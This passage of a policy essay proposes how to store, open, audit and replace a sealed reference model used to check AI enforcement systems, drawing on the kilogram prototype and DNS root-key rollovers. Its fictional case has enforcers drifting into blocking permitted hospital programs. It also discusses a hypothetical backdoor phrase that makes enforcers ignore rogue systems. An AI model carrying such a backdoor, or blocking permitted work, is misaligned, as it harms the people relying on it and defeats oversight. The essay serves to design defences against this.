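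The essay concedes that this would reduce arbitrariness but not eliminate it. A vote among copies corrects only random errors. If nine copies each have an independent 20% chance of a wrong verdict, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. But if all nine summaries leave out the same important fact, the vote does not help, because the copies cannot ask about an event they have never heard of. The copies also share weights, so they share any backdoor. Copies that examine a corrupted copy may also be affected by the arguments that corrupted it.

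When the disagreement persists, the essay recommends choosing an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. For AI enforcers, that option may be hard to identify, since blocking a hospital's system and ignoring a rogue one can both kill people. The panel should at least let opposing sides write separate briefings, have an outside expert write another, and publish them all afterwards. A verdict that holds under every briefing deserves much more weight than one that depends on who wrote the briefing.

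### A disputed comparison from start to finish

In the sixth year of the fictional example, the enforcers start shutting down hospital scheduling programs that copy themselves to a backup server during power cuts. The approved rules allow registered programs to copy themselves in this way. The operators say that criminals have been abusing the exception and that the enforcers have rightly become stricter. The regulator suspects drift and asks for a comparison.

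The regulator first orders the enforcers to refer registered hospital programs to human reviewers instead of blocking them, so patients don't have to wait for the result. Within three days, the holder proves it has the file, and a witnessed rehash gives the correct fingerprint. The enforcers' weights also match their registered hash. Nobody has replaced either model, so the change probably comes from what the enforcers have stored in memory.

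The operators then put the 400 recorded questions to the enforcers again. Twelve concern backup copies, and the enforcers now answer nine of those differently. This confirms the change in their behaviour without unsealing the original model, but it doesn't show what that model would have concluded if it had been told about the criminals.

The draft escrow terms have a gap here. They allow the model to be unsealed if the enforcers' score is too low two months in a row, or if the enforcers overlook or help a rogue system. But nine changed answers out of 400 leave the score at almost 98%, which could easily pass, and these enforcers blocked permitted systems rather than overlooking a rogue one. The terms should therefore also allow unsealing when enforcers repeatedly block systems that the approved rules permit.

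On day 10, the panel approves the request by two votes to one, with the developer's member against. The administrator publishes the notice, and a random draw picks custodians 2, 3, 5 and 7, with 1 and 6 as reserves.

Custodian 5 does not reply. By day 20, the auditor has tried the agreed emergency contact and visited the office, both without success. The custodian may be ill, under arrest or on the run, so the others treat the share as stolen. The remaining six refresh their shares, and custodian 1 takes the empty place.

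On day 40, custodian 3 records a refusal in the room. The session stops, because the others cannot know whether custodian 3 has been threatened or has noticed something wrong with the machine. The auditor hears the reason in private, because letting one refusal end the matter would give anyone picked in the draw the veto that the 4-of-7 rule is meant to deny them. A threat or a technical fault would postpone the opening until someone had investigated it. Custodian 3 instead objects that the questions ignore the criminals' attacks, and the auditor finds that the operators' briefing describes those attacks in detail. The next morning, custodian 6 replaces custodian 3, and custodians 1, 2, 6 and 7 open the model.

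Only custodian 4 was left in reserve, and the draw had not named them. If each custodian independently has an 80% chance of being available and willing, at least four out of six will agree about 90% of the time. Including the seventh raises this to about 97%, so the draw should list all seven in order. The opening would have failed if the rules had required every bloc of countries to take part and custodians 3 and 5 had been the only custodians from one bloc.

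The machine runs the original model on a list of 200 hospital programs that the enforcers blocked. It runs the list once with no briefing and then six more times, with briefings by the regulator, the operators and an outside expert, each in two orders. In all six briefed runs, the model would have allowed the same 150 programs and blocked the same 14. Its verdict on the other 36 depends on the briefing.

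The regulator orders the operators to reset the enforcers' memory to a state from before the change and to unblock the 150 programs. The 14 programs stay blocked, and human reviewers decide on the 36. The administrator publishes the request, the briefings, these totals, and the fact that one custodian refused and another was missing. Custodian 3 has 30 days to give the auditor a written reason, which will be published.

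The operators may still argue that the exception for backups has become too dangerous. They could be right, because the original shows only how the approved standard applies to the new facts, not whether the standard is still good. The people with authority to change the rules decide that, and they may then also need to correct or replace the original.

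## Correcting or replacing an original that is no longer trusted

From 1889 to 2019, a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris defined the kilogram. Its guardians kept it secure and rarely touched it, but they eventually had to replace it. This is a useful precedent for a reference model because everyone else's mass standards depended on a single original that nothing could correct.

### The kilogram in the vault

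The International Prototype of the Kilogram is a cylinder 39 millimetres high, made of 90% platinum and 10% iridium. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) stored it with six official copies behind three locks. *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) lists the keyholders as the bureau's director, the president of the committee that supervised access, and the French national archives. *Au revoir, kilogram* (Crease, 2010) describes a yearly inspection that started late because a strike delayed the keyholder from the archives. The three keyholders signed a statement that the cylinders were there, which did not establish that the prototype's mass was unchanged.

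After 1889, the BIPM weighed the prototype against other cylinders in only three campaigns, starting in 1939, 1988 and 2014. By about 1990, most of the official copies had gained around 50 micrograms relative to it, or 5 parts in 100 million. Weighing could not show whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype had become lighter, and Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for either change. NIST's *Kilogram* says a combination of both is most likely, and points out that the prototype's mass was always exactly one kilogram by definition, even if it lost metal. All the cylinders might also have drifted together, and comparing them with one another could not reveal that.

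The prototype was still useful. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that the gap between it and the official copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram since the previous campaign. But the mass unit that the BIPM maintained with its working standards was off by 35 micrograms. Comparison with the rarely used original exposed this error, and comparison with a reference model is meant to expose errors in AI enforcers in the same way.

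The supervising committee agreed in 2010 to replace the prototype kilogram only once new methods gave consistent results. The new definition, in force since 20 May 2019, fixes the value of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics. Any laboratory with the right equipment can now produce a kilogram without going to Paris to compare it with the prototype. One method balances a weight against an electromagnetic force, and another adds up the masses of the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

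Laboratories' results for the kilogram do not yet agree well enough for each laboratory to rely on its own. According to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025), ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, and their results contribute to a shared value. Since March 2026, laboratories whose measurements go back to the old prototype have had to subtract 12 micrograms per kilogram. This correction means old measurements can still be converted to the new standard.

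Like the prototype, a reference model always matches itself, whether its judgement is good or bad, so evidence against it has to come from elsewhere. But unlike a metal cylinder, a file can have thousands of exact copies. If two copies later differ, the published fingerprint shows which one has changed.

The 2019 solution would not work for a model, because no constant of nature determines how an AI enforcer should treat a hospital's backup program. Publishing the training data and method would help others train a similar model, but probably not an identical one, so people still have to approve each successor.

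### Five reasons for distrust

A fingerprint reveals only one of the five main reasons to stop trusting an original.

| What has gone wrong | Is the file still the approved one? | Is a successor necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The fingerprint does not match | No, at least in that copy | Only if no good copy survives |
| Someone finds a hidden flaw | Yes | Yes |
| The model no longer understands the world | Yes | Eventually |
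| Too few key shares remain | Yes, but nobody can open it | Only if no readable copy survives |
| Society's judgement has changed | Yes | Yes, once the rules have changed |

The procedures below are proposals based on the safeguards already described, and nobody appears to have tried them on a reference model.

If a stored copy fails its check, the holder should set it aside as evidence, and the other holders should check theirs the same day. The custodians can use the hash tree to find the damaged pieces and replace them from a good copy. A few scattered errors suggest a failing drive, while a completely different file suggests a swap. If all the copies match one another but not the published fingerprint, someone may have altered the fingerprint, so the custodians should compare it with the records that courts and newspapers hold. If no good copy survives, they can accept a readable one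 from anyone, even a thief, if it matches the fingerprint of the readable package.

A hidden flaw is harder to deal with because the file is exactly what the approvers sealed. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase makes the enforcers ignore one company's rogue systems and suspects that the original has the same backdoor.

1. The researcher tells the auditor in private, so that criminals don't learn the phrase.
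2. The custodians open the original, and two audit teams test the phrase on it. An allegation that neither team can reproduce is not enough, or anyone could get rid of an inconvenient original by inventing a flaw.
3. If the phrase works, the approvers suspend the original. The operators stop updating the enforcers, and human reviewers take over the affected cases.
4. The auditors test the sealed checkpoints to find out when the flaw appeared. They also review every past comparison that it could have distorted.
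5. The approvers commission a successor, from a different developer if they suspect that someone planted the flaw.

Nobody should repair the original file. A repaired file is a new model with a new fingerprint, and investigators may need the flawed one as evidence. Custodians also shouldn't rely on the flawed original to evaluate its successor, because it might favour one with the same backdoor.

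A sound model can become out of date, though at first the custodians can brief it on new events. In the hospital dispute, its verdict on 36 of 200 programs, or 18%, depended on the briefing. Custodians could record this share at every opening and begin a planned replacement if it exceeds a third at two openings in a row, because the people who write the briefings would by then be deciding too many cases. Forethought notes that an institution could avoid unfamiliar dilemmas by halting technological and social change, but custodians lack that power and few people would want them to have it.

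When a quorum is lost, nobody can open the file, even if it is undamaged. The custodians should create new shares as soon as one goes missing, because they cannot do so once only three remain. After that, they need a readable copy. If the developer kept one, auditors can check it against the published fingerprint and watch the custodians seal it under a new key, so nobody has to take the developer's word. The custodians should then destroy the old encrypted copies, since someone may find the missing shares. If no readable copy exists, the recorded questions and answers are the best remaining evidence of how the original behaved, but they are useful only if the custodians kept them under a separate key.

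The model may also work as its approvers intended, but the public may have changed its mind about how it should behave. The legislature or regulator with authority over the rules should then change them in public before anyone trains a successor. Officials would then list which of the 400 recorded questions need different answers, say 30. The successor would have to give the new answers to those 30 and could differ from the old original on at most 7 of the other 370, with a public explanation for each difference. Without this limit, someone could use a popular reform to introduce unrelated changes.

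### How the internet changes its root key

Replacing the internet's root key is the best-tested example of planned change. Many resolvers, the servers that look up internet addresses for users, store the public half of the root key to check signatures. If the key changed overnight, resolvers with only the old one would reject genuine answers.

Albania's national domain, .AL, had this problem on a smaller scale on 3 July 2026. Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) explains that the operator published a new key and withdrew the old one while the root records still pointed to the old one. People whose resolvers checked signatures could not reach Albanian government, bank and media sites. Three hours later, Cloudflare restored access by setting its resolver to skip the check. The operator later removed the key's root record, which left the whole domain without signature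 checking. If custodians botch the replacement of a reference model, operators may likewise run their enforcers without comparing them to a reference.

The root key's managers avoid such a gap by having the old key sign the new one. Under *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007), a resolver that receives a new key with a valid signature from a key it already trusts waits at least 30 days before trusting it. If the resolver receives a validly signed list without the new key during that time, it abandons the process and has to start again. This gives the owner a chance to cancel a key that a thief has added. StJohns also suggests keeping a better-protected stand-by key. The owner can recover as long as one trusted key is safe, but if thieves have them all, every operator must install a replacement by other means.

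The managers planned the first replacement for October 2017. A few months before that date, resolvers began to report automatically which keys they trusted. Some reports contradicted one another, and others suggested that resolvers still had only the old key. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that the managers postponed the change by a year to investigate and to contact software makers who had not added the new key. After the switch in October 2018, ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time, according to a statement quoted by APNIC Labs (2018). APNIC Labs thought the claim might deserve further investigation.

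ICANN meant to change the key every three years, but the second change came eight years after the first. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and the managers abandoned a key made in 2023 because the devices protecting it were nearing the end of their supported life. They made another in 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025. ICANN kept both keys valid for a period so that operators had time to prepare (ICANN, 2026).

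Measuring readiness was still difficult. Wessels and Arends report that after about 500 days, over 95% of the resolvers that sent reports trusted the new key. But APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) reports that an April 2026 test found the new key in use for fewer than 20% of users whose resolvers check signatures. The first survey counted resolvers while APNIC counted users, and one resolver may serve a single person or millions. APNIC's test also relied on an error message that prompts software to try another server. When APNIC added one more question to improve the test, the share fell from 17% to 12%.

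The switch went ahead on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and said it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two complaints in user forums. An administrator said mail had stopped on servers with older software, and a router owner said the device recognised only the old key. The small number of complaints suggests that APNIC's figure greatly understated readiness, though many people with a broken connection would not know the cause or report it.

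ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Some operators will probably keep it for years, since about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still had the 2010 key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation.

### Moving to a new reference model

Custodians could adapt these steps, with longer delays where a mistake would be harder to notice.

| Step | Root key | Reference model |
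|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Two months of public comment on the next change | Six months of comment on the reasons and the tests |
| Approval | Any properly generated key will do | An independent board tests the successor's judgement |
| Advance publication | 21 months before the switch | Two years before the switch, with both fingerprints signed |
| Overlap | Resolvers trust both keys | The custodians compare enforcers with both models, and the old one remains the standard |
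| Readiness | Two surveys with conflicting results | Reports from operators, and surprise tests of their systems |
| Postponement | One year, in 2017 | One year, and at most twice |
| Switch | A fixed public date | A fixed public date, with the old model on call for three months |
| Retirement | The old key loses all authority | The old model loses its authority, but its file stays sealed |

Replacing a model differs from replacing a key most in how the successor is approved. One random key is as good as another, so resolvers only have to check that the rightful owner chose it. A signature on a successor model shows that the custodians accepted it, but not that its judgement is sound. The example group could therefore appoint a board of nine people who did not train either model, hold no key share and do not operate enforcers. At least two audit teams would examine the successor and report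 separately to the board.

The board can still use the old original to find where the successor's answers differ. It would then have to explain each difference and publish the total, much as the BIPM publishes its 12-microgram correction. Ten years later, people could add up these totals to learn how far the standard had moved from the first original.

Outside review may attract few participants. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records only 12 submissions on a change that could affect much of the internet, although one came from ICANN's security advisory committee. The board should pay some experts to look for faults instead of waiting for volunteers.

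The surprise tests are meant to prevent a repeat of the confusion over the root key. An operator's report might show only that a computer has stored the new fingerprint. To test more than that, an auditor could submit an update for an enforcer that the old model's standard would accept and the new one would reject, and see whether the operator accepts it. If more than 2% of operators fail, the board could postpone the switch. It would have to set that limit before the results arrive, or opponents of the change could always find a reason to wait.

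### Whether anyone should be able to replace the original

Some people would prefer that the original have no successor. An amendment rule may give an attacker an easier target than the vault, because a government that can't obtain four key shares might still win a vote. The successor it chose would then have valid signatures and a matching fingerprint. Small losses can also add up over several replacements, as they do when each enforcer is compared only with the version before it. A captured board could help choose the next board, so one successful attack might affect every later original.

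The opposite fear is that a fixed original will preserve its makers' mistakes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In* warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term future, but also argues that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent later. It suggests that an institution might resist every change except those from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

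A standard's founders can also be too confident in its stability. Davis recounts that in 1927 the physicist Charles Édouard Guillaume predicted that the kilogram would stay stable to 1 part in 100 million for 10,000 years. The prototype and its official copies differed in mass by about five times that much within a century.

A ban on replacing the file would not prevent every change. Around 1990, the committee in charge of the kilogram decided that the unit's definition meant the prototype's mass just after washing. In 2014, washing removed 16.8 micrograms, about a third of the disputed drift. Officials could similarly alter a reference model's verdicts without replacing the file, by changing its system prompt, its settings or the score an enforcer needs to pass, so an amendment rule has to cover these changes too. If a fixed original became intolerable, a government could also stop using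 it, with no overlap or independent approval.

Whether to allow replacement depends partly on which is more likely, an attacker capturing the board or a mistake in the original going undiscovered. Nobody has measured either. It also depends on which error could be undone. If the custodians keep the old original, a later board can restore it after a bad replacement, unless the attacker still controls the board. If replacement is permanently ruled out, no authorised procedure could correct a flawed original. This favours allowing replacement but making it slow and difficult.

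To compare voting rules, suppose each of the nine board members has an independent 20% chance of being under an attacker's control. Controlled members always vote the wrong way, and the others always vote the right way.

| Rule for replacing the original | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that a necessary change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.31% | 8.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
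| 5 of 9, then 5 of 9 on a new board | 0.04% | 3.9% |

A supermajority prevents capture, but under the 7-of-9 rule three controlled members can block any correction. Requiring ordinary majorities on two separate boards gives almost the same protection and blocks far fewer necessary changes. If the votes are five years apart, the public also has time to notice an attack and replace the people behind it. This advantage disappears if one government controls the appointments throughout, since it could capture both boards.

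Five years is too long to keep using an original with a known backdoor. The board could therefore suspend an original by a simple majority for up to 180 days, and would need a new vote to extend the suspension. Operators could not update their enforcers during a suspension. This would discourage false alarms, because someone who wanted to introduce a corrupted update would gain nothing by suspending the original first.

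Expiry unless renewed protects against a different danger, that nobody reviews an old mistake because doing nothing is easier. If the original's authority lapsed after ten years, the board would have to defend keeping it. Renewal should require only a simple majority, because under a 7-of-9 rule three controlled members could end the original's authority by refusing to renew it. The chance of that is 26%, according to the table. The operators would also need to know in advance what happens after a lapse. The safest default is probably for the enforcers to continue without updates for a year while the board votes again.

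The renewal period could grow with experience, for instance from five years to ten and then twenty. Forethought notes that institutions could increase their stability gradually as they become more confident in their values. A short first period would give the first reviewers an early chance to correct mistakes. But lengthening the period gradually would also make permanent lock-in easier to begin, because no single extension would seem like the final decision.

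Keeping several originals from different developers would make a sudden takeover harder. Suppose there are three, a majority of them decides disputed cases, and the board may replace only one every five years. An attacker who won a board vote could replace one original, but would have to win another vote five years later to control the majority. A legitimate change of values would take just as long, and the custodians would have three models to guard.

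The originals also have to differ enough that comparing them can reveal their faults. The kilogram's official copies were made of the same alloy as the prototype and kept in the same safe, so comparing them with it could not reliably show whether they had all drifted together. Today's ten institutes use different kinds of apparatus, so they are less likely to share an error. Physicists can also combine the institutes' results because they all measure the same quantity. But when three AI models disagree about what an enforcer should permit, the right answer may not lie between theirs, and the majority may be wrong.

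All these rules are weak if a simple majority can repeal them. Changing the amendment rule should therefore require at least the same votes and delays as changing the original. Even so, a legislature could override the board by passing a new law, which no custody procedure can prevent.

The people who rely on the enforcers may still be able to refuse a successor. StJohns points out that the owner of a root key creates its successor, but each resolver's operator decides whether to accept it. Hospitals and power companies could likewise write the old model's fingerprint into their contracts and require their own consent to a new model. They would need custodians still willing to open the old original. If only some accepted the successor, the same program might be legal on one hospital's network and blocked on another's.
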